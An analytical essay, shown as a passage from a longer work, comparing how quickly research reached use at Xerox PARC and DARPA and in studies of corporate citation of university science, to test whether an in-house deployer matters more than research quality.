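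PARC then built about 35 laser printers itself. John Ellenby's group fitted laser heads to used Xerox 7000 copiers and called the result the Dover. IEEE Spectrum dates this to 1974, but IEEE's *Development of the First Laser Printer, 1971-1976* gives 1976. PARC sent the printers to other Xerox sites and some universities. Starkweather wanted to convert many more copiers. Customers had returned 25,000 of them at the end of their leases, and PARC could buy one for $700, but Xerox cut them up for scrap.

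Meanwhile a committee at Xerox was deciding which computer printer to manufacture. Starkweather's laser printer project had two or three people, while a rival project in Rochester had 30 and used a cathode ray tube. In 1974, about a week before the decision, Goldman thought the committee was leaning towards the tube. He commandeered a plane and took the vice presidents for planning and marketing to PARC to see the laser printer. Starkweather also proposed that the competing projects all print the same five documents. He included a sheet of graph paper because he knew the tube couldn't draw right angles well. He admits that he chose a test he could win, though he also thought customers would want a printer that could print anything. The committee chose the laser.

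Xerox announced its first laser printer, the 9700, in July 1977. Goldman blamed the delay on the company's insistence on basing it on its newest copier instead of the old 7000. The newer machine was twice as fast, but its light-sensitive belt responded to blue light, and the reliable lasers of the time were red. According to Rider, the engineers had to run a separate project to make a blue laser last long enough. The Dover shows that Xerox could have had a slower product on sale by 1976 at the latest. That product might not have sold as well, and Goldman and Starkweather had lost the argument over which copier to use.

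The laser printer took about two years to go from first prints to regular use by colleagues at PARC, if we accept the 1973 date, and about five and a half years to become a product. The transistor took about five years to reach the telephone network. So Xerox, a company notorious for wasting its research, brought a laser printer to market about as fast as the Bell System put the transistor to work, even though Bell had systems engineers and branch laboratories. The technologies differ and the milestones don't match exactly, but the comparison gives us reason to doubt that Bell was fast and Xerox was slow.

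### IBM's printer

IBM brought out a laser printer before Xerox did. IBM (1975) issued an introductory manual for its 3800 laser printer in February 1975, before the machine was available, and the Computer History Museum's *IBM 3800 Model 1 laser printer* dates the printer to the same year. Starkweather recalls that IBM announced it a few weeks before Xerox's 9700, but the manual's date rules that out. The 3800 printed more than 350 pages a minute on continuous paper, while the 9700 printed 120 a minute on separate sheets at a higher resolution.

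IBM got to market first even though Xerox had both the inventor and a suitable factory. *Personal Recollections of the Xerox 9700 Electronic Printing System*, by Preksto and Marples, reproduces an interview in which Starkweather says that Xerox could reuse its copier technology, while IBM had to create its own at much greater expense.

IBM also built and sold its own products, however, so this case does not show that independent research works better. IBM differed from Xerox in what it already sold. Most computer printing at the time came from IBM mainframes, so a faster printer was an obvious addition to its business. For Xerox, the printer meant entering a new market and connecting its machine to another company's computers. The comparison suggests that the deployer's existing customers matter as much as its ownership of the laboratory.

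### Ethernet and the graphical interface

Ethernet and the graphical interface were further from the copier business than the printer was. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs developed Ethernet, which linked Altos by a shared cable. Each machine waited until the cable was free before sending a message, and if two messages collided, each sender waited a random time before trying again. Diana Merry programmed the first overlapping windows on an Alto in 1973.

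| Result | First working at PARC | In use at PARC | First Xerox product | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser printer | Late 1971 | 1973, more widely from 1974 or 1976 | 9700, 1977 | IBM 3800, 1975 |
| Ethernet | 1973 | By 1975 | Office system, 1979 | 3Com, founded 1979, funded to develop hardware in 1981 |
| Overlapping windows | 1973 | By 1975 | Star workstation, 1981 | Apple Lisa, 1983; Macintosh, 1984 |

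Xerox took about five and a half years to release its first product based on the printer, six for Ethernet and eight for the windows. We would expect this order if the deployer's business mattered, but it's weak support for premise 2. The difference between the printer and Ethernet is too small to mean much, and the Star, the product with the windows, was a far bigger project than either because Xerox had to develop a computer, its software and the office equipment to go with it.

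The last two columns are more surprising. Xerox was selling Ethernet before 3Com, the company Metcalfe founded, had begun developing hardware, and it was selling a computer with windows before Apple was. A competitor reached the market first only with the printer, the product that best suited Xerox's business. This differs from the usual account of PARC, in which Xerox left its inventions unsold while other companies rushed them to market.

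Xerox's trouble with Ethernet and the Star came after the first sale. A Star cost $16,995, and a three-user system with the network and a shared printer cost more than $100,000. Customers had to buy the whole system from Xerox and couldn't add another company's equipment or software. Other companies, which sold the technologies differently, brought them into general use.

### The companies that left

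Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar, traced 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He and Richard Rosenbloom then studied six of them closely. They argue that a technology's value depends on the business model, meaning who will buy it, what they will pay for, and which parts of the product the company makes itself.

Xerox owed its success to an unusual business model. Its first major office copier, the 914, cost about $2,000 to make when a typical office copier sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. Xerox then leased it for $95 a month, with a charge of 4 cents for every copy after the first 2,000. Customers made 2,000 copies a day. From then on Xerox favoured fast machines that printed many pages, which it built, sold and serviced itself.

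The 9700 laser printer suited Xerox's business model well. Starkweather says each printer had to print 300,000 pages a month to break even, and the average was 1.5 million. But Ethernet was most useful when it connected equipment from many manufacturers, and Xerox made its money by supplying everything itself.

Metcalfe left PARC in January 1979 and founded 3Com that June. Xerox licensed its four Ethernet patents to him for $1,000. It had reason to charge so little, because it wanted its printers and workstations to connect to another manufacturer's minicomputers and hoped he would help make Ethernet a common standard. 3Com did best selling cards that let IBM personal computers share files and printers. It sold them through independent dealers, although Metcalfe had planned to use his own sales force.

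Adobe started with an argument about Interpress, PARC's language for telling a printer how to draw a page. John Warnock and Charles Geschke wanted to make it an open standard, but the head of Xerox's printing division couldn't see how the company would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of debate, Warnock and Geschke left in 1982. Their new company first planned to sell complete publishing systems, much as Xerox would have done. Steve Jobs of Apple told them he wanted only their software, not the hardware. They refused, and he came back and asked for a licence. Licensing software became their business, and by June 2000 Adobe was worth more than Xerox.

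SynOptics also changed its plans. It set out to run Ethernet over optical fibre, then discovered that it could use the copper wiring customers had already installed for IBM networks. Documentum designed its document-management software to work with equipment its customers already owned. The researchers count SynOptics, Documentum, 3Com and Adobe as successes.

The other two companies failed. Metaphor, founded in 1982, helped non-programmers search company databases, but sold its software only as part of a system with its own hardware. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks sold electronic whiteboards that people in different places could share. It relied on expensive manufacturing and Xerox's sales force, and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

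Chesbrough and Rosenbloom conclude that the successful companies moved away from Xerox's way of doing business and the failures stayed too close to it. This is plausible, but they chose the six companies to illustrate different business models and knew how each had turned out. Metaphor's founder, David Liddle, replied that he had to make the entire system because there were no standards to build on in 1982. Documentum also complicates the idea that the companies simply had to escape from Xerox, since it used Xerox's sales force at first and did very well.

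These histories strengthen one part of premise 2 but weaken the conclusion people want to draw from it. Warnock and Geschke's skill at computer science didn't change when they left PARC, but their work now had a company willing to sell it on its own. So the deployer made a large difference, as the premise says, but it wasn't the company that employed them when they did the research. A researcher who believes that deployment matters most might reasonably look for a deployer whose business suits the result, wherever that deployer is.

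### Distance from the copier business

Goldman put the new centre a long way from Rochester because, according to Starkweather, he feared that a laboratory in New York would end up making copiers like everyone else. The laser printer is good evidence that Goldman was right to worry. While Starkweather worked near the copier business, his manager could cancel the project. Moving to PARC gave him a budget and colleagues who needed a printer. His project then beat a rival in Rochester that had about ten times as many staff and was closer to the people who made the decision.

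Starkweather benefited from getting away from one division of Xerox while staying inside a company that otherwise had almost everything he needed. He built his printer on a Xerox 7000 because it was the company's only copier with a drum that responded to red light. Xerox had put the drum into production partly because he had suggested it, before he left, to fix a mistake in the copier's optics. A university could also have protected him from his boss, but it was unlikely to have both the right drum and an executive with a plane.

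The distance that made PARC hard for Xerox to interfere with also made it easy to ignore. In 1978 PARC built a portable computer called the Notetaker, and Larry Tesler spent a year flying around the country with it to see Xerox executives. Some of them promised to buy 20,000 if he first talked to somebody in Virginia, and then to somebody in Connecticut. The company was so spread out that the meeting he needed never took place. Many managers also saw PARC as a place full of strange people with beards, and the researcher Richard Shoup admitted that some of his colleagues encouraged this view.

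Starkweather needed protection early, when he had only an idea and a crude demonstration and a critic could still easily kill the project. Tesler needed somebody to make a decision later, when he already had a working machine. It would help if a laboratory could be far from its parent at the start of a project and nearby at the end. The printer came fairly close to this, since the Pasadena engineer arrived once there was something to copy, but PARC had no such arrangement for its computers.

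### What Xerox got for its money

A good reply to all this is that PARC paid for itself. IEEE Spectrum judged that profits from the laser printer more than repaid Xerox's investment in the centre's first decade. The Wall Street Journal's *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox* (2020) puts the 9700 printer's price at $295,000 and its revenue at more than $1 billion a year. Chesbrough's *Graceful exits and missed opportunities* (2002) describes a series of deliberate attempts by Xerox to manage the companies that left, and disputes the popular view that it simply let its technology go. Chesbrough still thinks Xerox gave up a lot of value by keeping only the companies that fitted its strategy.

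This seems a fair defence of Xerox. Kay said that the company had offered ten years of funding and never promised to make products. The defence also helps the case for in-house deployers, since the result that repaid Xerox was the one its existing business knew how to sell. But one very profitable printer can cover the cost of many inventions that never reach a customer, so a researcher can infer little about a particular project's prospects from the return on the whole laboratory. Jim Mitchell, who worked on programming languages at PARC, remembered his frustration at watching Apple release the Lisa when PARC had better prototypes.

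## DARPA and the armed services as its buyers

Xerox's chief executive could have ordered the company to build the Alto III, but nobody at DARPA can give such orders to the Army, the Navy or the Air Force, which have their own budgets, laboratories and favourite projects.

This puts DARPA somewhere between Bell Labs and an outside inventor. Unlike AT&T's operating companies, an armed service can buy from any contractor. But DARPA and the services both answer to the Secretary of Defense.

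### Separate budgets

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), DARPA comes under the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. This official sets technology priorities for the whole department but has no legal authority to certify that the services' budgets match them. A service can still decline to spend much on a technology that the under secretary calls critical. GAO suggested that Congress change this. The Army, Navy and Air Force disagreed, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders should have more control over services' tech budgets, GAO suggests* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* quotes their reply that further limits would restrict their autonomy "to an unacceptable degree".

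The services' money also arrives slowly. GAO says it can take almost two years for a project proposed in the budget to receive funds. If a service waits for DARPA's final demonstration before asking for money, it may have nothing to spend on the project for most of that time. Meanwhile, DARPA's programme manager may leave and the contractor may move its engineers to other work. Bell probably avoided this wait because Western Electric paid part of its development costs.

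People in defence call the gap between research and purchase the "valley of death". Lack of money is only part of the reason technologies fail to cross it. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) explains that some potentially viable ones fail because they are not mature enough for the officials who buy weapons. Since fiscal 2022 the Pentagon has had a fund to help small companies across the gap, but only with products that are ready to use.

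### Three routes out of DARPA

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a Potomac Institute for Policy Studies study that DARPA paid for, is one of the fullest records of what became of DARPA's results. The institute found records of at least 124 unclassified products that had moved to the services in about forty years, including 50 in the 1990s. It counted a product if a service was using it or had adopted it in a major development programme, so some of the products counted were for weapons that no soldier had used yet.

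The 50 products from the 1990s took three routes:

| Route | Products | Rated "very significant" |
|---|---|---|
| From DARPA directly to a service's acquisition office | 30 (60%) | 13 |
| Through a company that invested its own money, then to a service | 15 (30%) | 13 |
| Through a service's research laboratory | 5 (10%) | 0 |

The institute rated a product "significant" if it made the transition at all, and "very significant" if its use was widespread or important. It had a third rating, "disruptive", for products that dramatically changed how a service operated, but gave it to no product from the 1990s. If we score the first two ratings as 1 and 2, the products that went through industry have an average score of 1.87, the direct ones 1.43 and the laboratory ones 1.0.

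The products that depended most on outside companies had the highest average impact. One was a module from Lucent that converted light signals into electrical ones. Lucent needed a large civilian market to bring the module's price down, and looked for one in fibre-optic connections to homes. The Army then used the module in gyroscopes for its Bradley Fighting Vehicles, saving about $400 on each.

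This counts against the view that the best route is the shortest one to an in-house deployer, but it shouldn't be given too much weight. The ratings were the researchers' own judgement, and counting widespread use as impact favours anything with civilian customers. Companies also choose what to fund, and presumably avoid products they expect to fail.

The shares cover only successes, so they don't measure a programme's chance of success on each route. The direct route produced 60% of the successes, but if DARPA had aimed 90% of its programmes at direct purchase, that route would have had the worst success rate of the three.

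### Eighteen programmes from one year

To learn how often programmes failed, the Potomac Institute traced the new programmes it could identify from fiscal 1991, leaving out one on illegal drugs. It found 18, of which 12 (67%) had made the transition. The researchers had expected about 25%. They suspected they found more successes because they had looked harder, since their earlier list of products from the 1990s included only half of these successes.

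The 67% is also generous because a programme counted as a success if any of its products succeeded. One programme paid for 14 projects to put ceramic parts into existing military machines, and by 2001 three of the 14 were in the field. Ceramic parts for a diesel engine passed their tests, but the Army said it had no opportunity to install them. Ceramic bearings for the Harrier jet also passed, but the Navy dropped the project.

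If having a buyer matters, programmes designed around buyers should have succeeded more often. Five of the 18 were "insertion" programmes, meant to get technology into military systems sooner, and four of those succeeded. Another four were consortia, in which a group of organisations shared the work and costs with DARPA, and three of those succeeded. Together, seven of these nine programmes succeeded, compared with five of the other nine.

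The gap between 78% and 56% is a difference of only two programmes. If the type of programme made no difference and the 12 successes fell at random among the 18 programmes, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 31% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test: of the 48,620 ways to pick nine programmes out of 18, 15,070 include at least seven of the successes.

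### Why six of them failed

The reasons for the six failures are more informative than the percentages. Two of them had mainly technical causes. Tiny electron emitters for high-frequency radar were so difficult to develop that a Navy laboratory was still working on them in 2001. A feasibility study on measuring the brightness of lasers that could attack satellites concluded that the measurements would work only under very favourable conditions. They had also become less urgent because the Cold War was ending.

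The contractor developing a fuel cell for an unmanned submarine never got past the first phase, and no submarine would have been available soon even if it had.

Two other programmes produced working technology that did not reach the services. In one, Micron developed a computer memory chip and sold it commercially. In the other, DARPA spent about $68.6 million from 1991 to 1998 on thin sheets of artificial diamond for drawing heat out of electronics. Diamond conducts heat more than five times as well as the usual material, and its price fell from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The services still refused it because they would have had to re-engineer existing systems to fit it, and overheating wasn't a critical problem for them.

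The last failure was a set of three small medical projects. The services reportedly said that if they wanted any of this work done, they would do it themselves.

So in two cases, and perhaps a third, the research was good enough but had no military buyer. This supports premise 2, since those projects lacked a deployer, though the radar emitters show that a willing buyer can't use something that doesn't work yet. The diamond is also a less clear case than it looks. If usefulness is part of quality, as it was with Pierce's vacuum tubes at Bell Labs, then a superb solution to a problem the services could tolerate was not entirely good research for their purposes.

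The High Performance Distributed Experiment, or HiPer-D, is a good comparison for the diamond, since both were successful insertion programmes from 1991. HiPer-D was a way of running Aegis, the Navy's computer-controlled weapons system, on a network of commercial computers. The Navy was then building the fifth version of Aegis and designing the sixth, but DARPA's programme manager aimed for the seventh from the start, and worked on it with the Navy and its main contractor. The Navy put the design into its guidance for that version in 1998 and planned to install it on about 50 existing ships.

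The diamond had no committed buyer. Having one seems to have determined whether a technology was adopted in these cases, though the Navy had committed partly because its old Aegis computers were underpowered and their software was hard to maintain.

### How long the programmes took

None of these figures measures speed. The Potomac Institute says only that it typically takes five to twenty years from the start of DARPA's work to a system in the field. But its case studies contain enough dates to calculate how long some of the programmes took.

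| Programme | Work began | Working version | Adoption or use | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on armour for Marine Corps vehicles | Autumn 1990 | Within 90 days | On 75 vehicles within 90 days | Under 0.25 |
| Small lasers for optical links | 1991 | No firm date | On civilian sale in 1996 | 5 |
| SPEAKeasy military radio | 1991 | 1995 | Navy decided to use it in 1997 | 6 |
| HiPer-D | 1991 | No firm date | In the Navy's design guidance in 1998 | 7 |
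| Superconducting electronics | 1991 | 1994 or 1995 | First parts in the field about five years later | 8 or 9 |
| High-definition displays | 1989 | No firm date | First deliveries for Abrams tanks in March 1999 | 10 |
| Diamond sheets | 1991 | No firm date | None by 2001 | None |

The last column includes the time spent on research, so it overstates the lag. Only two of the longer programmes have a date for a first working version. Their lags were about two years for the radio and about five for the superconducting parts, and neither is clearly longer than the lag for the transistor or the laser printer. This might be a coincidence, since there are so few cases and their milestones don't quite match. Still, there is no sign here that buyers who were free to refuse were slower than AT&T.

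The armour took much less time than anything else in the table because DARPA already had the parts. As the Gulf War approached, the Secretary of Defense asked for protection for the Marines' light vehicles against Iraqi artillery. DARPA had a tough ceramic and metal composite and a fabric that fastened like Velcro, which it combined into tiles. The 90 days cover only the time DARPA took to equip the vehicles, because the war ended before they could go into combat.

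Stealth aircraft are the obvious example of a result with a committed buyer. The military took over the stealth programmes, or ran them jointly with DARPA, for the prototype tests, so it was involved before the technology was finished. DARPA's test aircraft Have Blue led to the F-117. But the institute gives only "the 1980s" as the date for stealth, which is too vague to calculate a lag.

HiPer-D and SPEAKeasy offer a better-dated contrast. SPEAKeasy was a radio that used software to do the work of several separate sets. According to the institute, it did very well in an Army exercise in April 1996, but about six months later DARPA's new director decided to end the agency's work on it 30 months early. The Army said it had no money budgeted to continue, and the Air Force said it wanted a product, not just a technology. They eventually agreed to keep the research going at a low level.

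Then SPEAKeasy's programme manager happened to mention the radio to a Pentagon official at a retirement event. The official was excited and set up a working group, and in December 1997 an under secretary directed all the services to adopt the design. The Navy, which had paid nothing towards the research, was the first to use it. It decided that year to base a new radio on the technology and later bought production quantities from Motorola.

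HiPer-D, which had a committed buyer in the Navy, took seven years to get into a design document, while SPEAKeasy, which had two reluctant buyers, took six years to get a decision to use it. These are different milestones, so the one-year difference means little, but the Navy's commitment clearly didn't make HiPer-D quick. It did make adoption much less likely to fail, since HiPer-D mostly had to wait for the next version of Aegis, while SPEAKeasy could easily have ended in 1996.

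The buyer's next system can take a long time to arrive. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quotes auditors who found that the Pentagon's costliest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The headline mistakes this total time for the delay. The audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), says the department still struggles to deliver technologies quickly. If a DARPA component has to go into a new ship or aircraft, even an enthusiastic buyer can't use it until that ship or aircraft is ready.

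### Orders from above

The services can refuse DARPA, but the Secretary of Defense can overrule them, which is how the Army got the M-16 rifle. DARPA had no part in designing it. A company called Fairchild had proposed the rifle as the AR-15, and the Army's chief of staff had rejected it in favour of the heavier M-14. DARPA bought 1,000 AR-15s and had troops test them in combat in Vietnam, starting in late 1961. An inspector general found that the Army had been biased towards the M-14. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, stopped production of the M-14 and spent the money on AR-15s.

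The AR-15 is the closest case in DARPA's record to one where the quality of the result stayed fixed. The rifle was much the same in 1963 as when the Army turned it down, and the delay came from the customer. But quality still mattered. DARPA's contribution was to show how good the rifle was, and McNamara had test reports from Vietnam to justify overruling the Army.

Senior officials have also moved whole programmes out of DARPA. *The DARPA Model* says that John Foster, then the Pentagon's head of research, required the agency to hand over DEFENDER, its large missile-defence programme. It also says that DARPA's early space work went to NASA, and that about half the agency's staff left to follow it or to work on military space programmes.

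Sharing a department with its buyers, then, helps DARPA mostly by letting it appeal to someone above them. Gary Starkweather made a similar appeal at Xerox when his manager tried to stop the laser printer. An outside inventor has no shared superior to appeal to. But a Secretary of Defense has time for very few projects like the rifle, and SPEAKeasy got a senior official's attention by luck.

An order may not be enough, either. The Secretary had asked for the vehicle armour, but the Marines still doubted that the tiles would stay on in combat. They changed their minds after someone accidentally drove a test vehicle into a gully and the crash badly damaged it without knocking off a tile. Even then, the purchase went ahead only after a member of Congress added money for it to the budget.

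A change of leadership can also undo a commitment. DARPA and the Navy agreed to develop the Arsenal Ship, a cheap vessel with a small crew and many weapons. The programme ended after a new Chief of Naval Operations took over.

DARPA does have one advantage over Bell's researchers. It has several possible buyers under the same owner, whereas a Bell researcher whose idea the telephone company rejected had no other buyer inside AT&T. In the 1970s, DARPA paid for a rocket belt that would let a soldier fly. The Army never used it, but the belt's unusually efficient engine ended up in the Tomahawk cruise missile.

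### Demand and its cost

In 2015 GAO reviewed how DARPA's results reached users. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers a period in which the agency successfully completed 150 programmes, but DARPA's records were too inconsistent for GAO to calculate a reliable success rate. Instead, the auditors examined a random sample of ten completed programmes and identified four factors that helped:

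- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to an area in which DARPA had a sustained interest
- collaboration with the organisations that might take the technology over
- achieving the programme's technical goals

GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important. Both were generally visible when a programme started, while the other two appeared later.

Demand ranks above technical achievement, but this supports premise 2 less strongly than it first appears to. If the sample contained only programmes that DARPA had completed successfully, most of the research in it was probably sound, and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much. The demand could also be commercial, so it didn't have to come from an in-house deployer. Sustained interest reflects the patience of the research's funder, not its buyer.

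GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. The agency left it largely to programme managers, gave them little transition training and did not regularly check their plans. GAO made three recommendations: more checks, more training and wider sharing of technical data. The Pentagon declined them, and GAO eventually closed all three as not implemented.

There is a reasonable case for this, though it could also be negligence. DARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, argued in 1958 that if the military had to establish a requirement before research could begin, "then by definition it is no longer research". In 1999 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned DARPA against requiring a service's support at the start of a programme, because high-risk ideas were unlikely to get it.

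The other Pentagon programmes in GAO's 2026 report are examples of research done closer to the buyer. Three of them pay for prototypes, usually over one to three years, and 42 of their 50 projects in fiscal 2023 (84%) made the transition, compared with 67% for DARPA's programmes from 1991. But these projects are generally shorter and less ambitious than DARPA's, and a handover to a service programme counts as success. An earlier GAO review found that most of the Pentagon's transition programmes did not track projects after handover, so they did not know how many were ever useful.

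One of the three prototype programmes also raises doubts about the measure. Navy officials complained that the programme chose projects that did not always match the Navy's priorities, yet 19 of its 23 projects made the transition, almost the same rate as in the other two. A recorded handover therefore seems a poor test of whether anybody wanted the result. It is also possible, but less likely, that demand matters less than GAO thought in 2015.

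The Potomac Institute's ratings suggest that DARPA's work might have less impact when it stays close to its buyers. All four successful insertion programmes from 1991 got the lowest impact rating. The institute judged that demand from the services was the main motive for about three quarters of the products from the 1990s. But stealth and the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, started as ideas that DARPA had to push on its customers. If DARPA had waited for a service to commit before starting work, it would probably have had a better transition rate but might have missed both.

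## Whether the customer or the quality of the research explains short lags

HiPer-D and the diamond sheets may have fared differently because the Navy had committed itself to HiPer-D, while no service had asked for the sheets. But a computer network for warships and a sheet of artificial diamond also differ in many other ways, any of which might be the real reason.

Premise 2, that the deployer mattered more than the quality of the research, needs cases in which one varies while the other stays fixed. Premise 3, that the deployer caused the speed and would do so outside monopolies and hardware, also needs cases in which something unrelated to the research decided who had a deployer. The AR-15 rifle, which the Army refused until the Secretary of Defense overruled it, is about the closest example in the three labs' histories, but it is only one case.

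### Why three famous labs can't settle it

People write about Bell Labs, PARC and DARPA because their results were so influential, which makes them a poor sample for studying how quickly research gets used. Suppose one laboratory puts nine of every ten results to use within five years, and another only one in ten. A historian who picks three celebrated successes from each may well find the same short lag at both, because the laboratories differ in the results that have been forgotten.

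Quality is also hard to judge after the fact. The transistor looks like superb research partly because it is now used in so many devices, and engineers improved it a great deal once it was in use. If adoption makes a result look better, quality and adoption will be correlated even if quality had no influence on adoption. A fair test would need experts to rate each result while it was new.

Besides an in-house customer, Bell Labs had a monopoly's money, talented researchers and a field ripe for big advances, and it was not unusual in this. According to Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, the companies likely to invest in research were large, close to the technological frontier and in industries with few competitors. They invested especially in disciplines where American universities lagged. So companies with laboratories already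 differed from those without them before the research began, and comparing company research with university research partly means comparing different disciplines.

Even with perfect data, the word "more" in premise 2 would be hard to interpret, because which factor matters more depends on how much each varies among the results we look at. Suppose an in-house deployer cuts the lag by four years, and replacing an average result with an excellent one cuts it by three. The deployer seems to matter more. But replacing a useless result with an excellent one saves an unlimited amount of time, because nobody would ever have used the useless one. Quality may not have varied much at a laboratory as selective as Bell.

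### Discoveries made twice

Two teams sometimes make the same discovery independently at about the same time. When one team works for a company and the other for a university, the situation resembles having the eight physicists and their amplifier in two buildings at once. In *Made in academia*, Bikard (2018) used such cases to find out whether inventors treat the same discovery differently depending on where it came from.

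In 1996, for example, researchers at Millennium Pharmaceuticals and at Rockefeller University each reported a mutation that explained why a strain of diabetic mice became obese. Five years later a San Diego company called X-Ceptor invented a method of treating obesity and several other diseases. Its patent cited 28 scientific publications, including Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

To find more of these twins, Bikard started with 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals and looked at which papers they cited together. Scientists who think two teams deserve equal credit usually put both references in the same bracket. He kept a pair of papers if most articles that cited either one cited both, and always side by side. That left 720 pairs, of which 49 had one paper from a company and one from a university. Some papers appeared in more than one pair, so the 49 pairs covered 39 discoveries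 and 90 papers.

The twin papers seem alike. They appeared 2.2 months apart on average, and 24 of the 39 sets appeared back to back in a journal. Bikard hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the papers without knowing who had written them. The researchers thought the university papers were more detailed, but found no other consistent difference.

He then took 479 US patents that cited at least one of the papers within five years of the discovery, and recorded which twins each patent cited. The patents cited the company papers in 74% of possible cases and the university papers in 62%. After adjusting for differences between the papers, such as their level of detail and country of origin, Bikard estimated that a patent was 23% less likely to cite the university's paper than the company's.

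The 23% is easier to understand with some rough arithmetic. The inventors cited every twin in about 43% of cases, showing no preference. In the other 57% they were twice as likely to cite the company's paper. Out of 100 patents, about 81 would cite the company's paper (43 plus 38) and about 62 the university's (43 plus 19), which is roughly 23% fewer.

The inventors had a choice between papers on the same discovery, so its content probably doesn't explain which one they preferred. An ordinary comparison of company papers with university papers could not have ruled out that explanation. Companies study more practical questions, so inventors would cite their papers more often even if they didn't care who had done the work.

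Personal connections don't explain it well either. The gap remained when Bikard excluded cases in which an inventor had ever written a paper with one of the scientists. Inventors at universities had much the same preference as inventors at companies, and papers from universities like Harvard and MIT did no better than papers from less prestigious ones.

His interviews suggest that the reason is distrust. A senior scientist at a biotechnology company told him that the company would put a lot of weight on promising data from a competitor, but would be much more sceptical of the same data from an academic laboratory. People in the industry had often been unable to repeat academic results. An immunologist in Canada complained that companies suspected academics of fudging their data to get money.

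### What the 23% leaves out

Bikard excluded every patent from an organisation where one of the paper's authors worked, so if Millennium had patented a treatment based on its own discovery, that patent would not have counted. The study therefore leaves out the in-house deployer, the one user that premise 2 is about, and its result does not prove that research inside a company gets used more. The estimate would still be 23% if Millennium had used its own discovery ten years before anyone else, or had never used it.

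A patent's citation of a paper also doesn't show first use or general use, since many patents never become products. An inventor who cites only Millennium's paper has still learned about the mutation, so the discovery may reach the inventor just as soon, though the university's scientists lose some credit. A university discovery with no twin in industry might fare worse, because no company would have confirmed it. Bikard could not measure this, since he had no twin to compare it with.

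He came closest to measuring lag by comparing early patents with later ones. When inventors had to choose between the university's paper and the company's, the odds of their citing the university's were about 0.40 in the first year or so after publication, 0.54 after two or three years and 0.59 after four or five. If this trend is real, the fact that a discovery comes from a university delays inventors' attention more than it prevents it. But with only 39 discoveries, nearly all in the life sciences, the three figures could easily differ by chance.

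Inventors may also be right to be sceptical of academic research. Bikard cites estimates that other researchers can reproduce between 11% and 49% of academic studies, and he declines to say whether inventors should give universities more attention. If company papers are more reliable on average, an inventor who prefers them is using the company's name as a rough guide to quality. Quality then matters a great deal, but the inventor is relying on the average expected from a type of organisation rather than judging the particular paper.

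### Papers, patents and people

The inventors in Bikard's study had found some university science to cite. Whether more university science leads companies to invent more is a separate question. It is harder to answer because a boom in semiconductors, for example, would increase research at universities and chip companies at the same time.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, dealt with this problem by predicting federal agencies' research budgets from the makeup of the congressional subcommittees that draft them. These agencies fund much university research, and their budgets tend to be larger when the majority party has a slim majority on the subcommittee and when more of the subcommittee's members are Democrats. The researchers traced the predicted money to the fields, PhD supervisors and patents that each agency supported, and from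 there to companies working on similar things. A company whose fields depended on an agency with a larger predicted budget would get more relevant science for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

The study covered 3,372 publicly traded US companies from 1986 to 2015 and measured university papers, university patents and new PhDs separately. To identify the PhDs relevant to each company, a language model compared dissertation abstracts with the abstracts of the company's patents. It matched Arifur Rahman's MIT dissertation, on the connections inside computer chips, with the chipmaker Lattice. None of the matching patents cited the dissertation, but Lattice hired Rahman in 2001 and he later produced a number of patents there.

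| One standard deviation more of | Company's patents | Company's papers | Eminent scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant new PhDs | 53% more | 22% more | 9% more |
| Relevant university patents | 51% fewer | 33% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Relevant university papers | No clear effect | Little effect | Little effect |

A standard deviation is a very large change here, about one and a half times the average for PhDs and nearly twice the average for university patents. A 10% increase in relevant PhDs led to about 3% more company patents, while a 10% increase in university patents led to about 2.5% fewer company patents.

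A simple comparison is also misleading for university patents. It suggests that companies with more relevant university patents around them patented more, but the political method shows that they patented less. The researchers think that start-ups were selling the universities' inventions in competition with established companies, because those companies also became less profitable. If so, the inventions may have reached customers anyway, as PARC's did through 3Com and Adobe.

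The weak effect of papers looks like bad news for anyone who publishes a result and hopes a company will pick it up. A revised version of the study, which *Management Science* accepted in 2026 according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026), is worded more mildly. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, as it is now titled, reports in its abstract "little direct contemporaneous response on average" to university publications, but also that papers did more for companies in the life sciences and for those near the technological frontier.

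The word "contemporaneous" matters here because a study that looked for an early response would find almost nothing if a company took fifteen years to use a paper. The result could therefore mean that companies ignore papers or that they use them slowly, and someone who believes that research done outside a company has long lags would expect slow use.

The method also assumes that a subcommittee's politics affects a company only through university science. The researchers adjusted for federal grants and contracts to the company itself, but the same politics may influence its business in other ways. Despite these doubts, this is the best evidence so far that something other than quality affects whether companies benefit from research. Universities produce PhDs and papers together, often from the same projects, and companies responded much more to the PhDs than to the papers.

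### Research that companies use themselves

Bikard left out the patents that show what happens inside a company. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) compared how often companies' patents cited their own scientists' papers with how often rivals' patents did, and found that companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. An earlier manuscript with the same title (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) gives the details and covers about 800,000 papers by American companies from 1980 to 2015.

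Only 734 of the 2,781 companies that published research ever cited any of it in their own patents, while 984 had papers that other companies' patents cited. Among the companies with cited papers, outsiders cited those papers an average of 8.6 times a year, compared with 3.9 times for the company itself. But there were thousands of outside companies, so a company was still far more likely to use its own research than any one outsider was.

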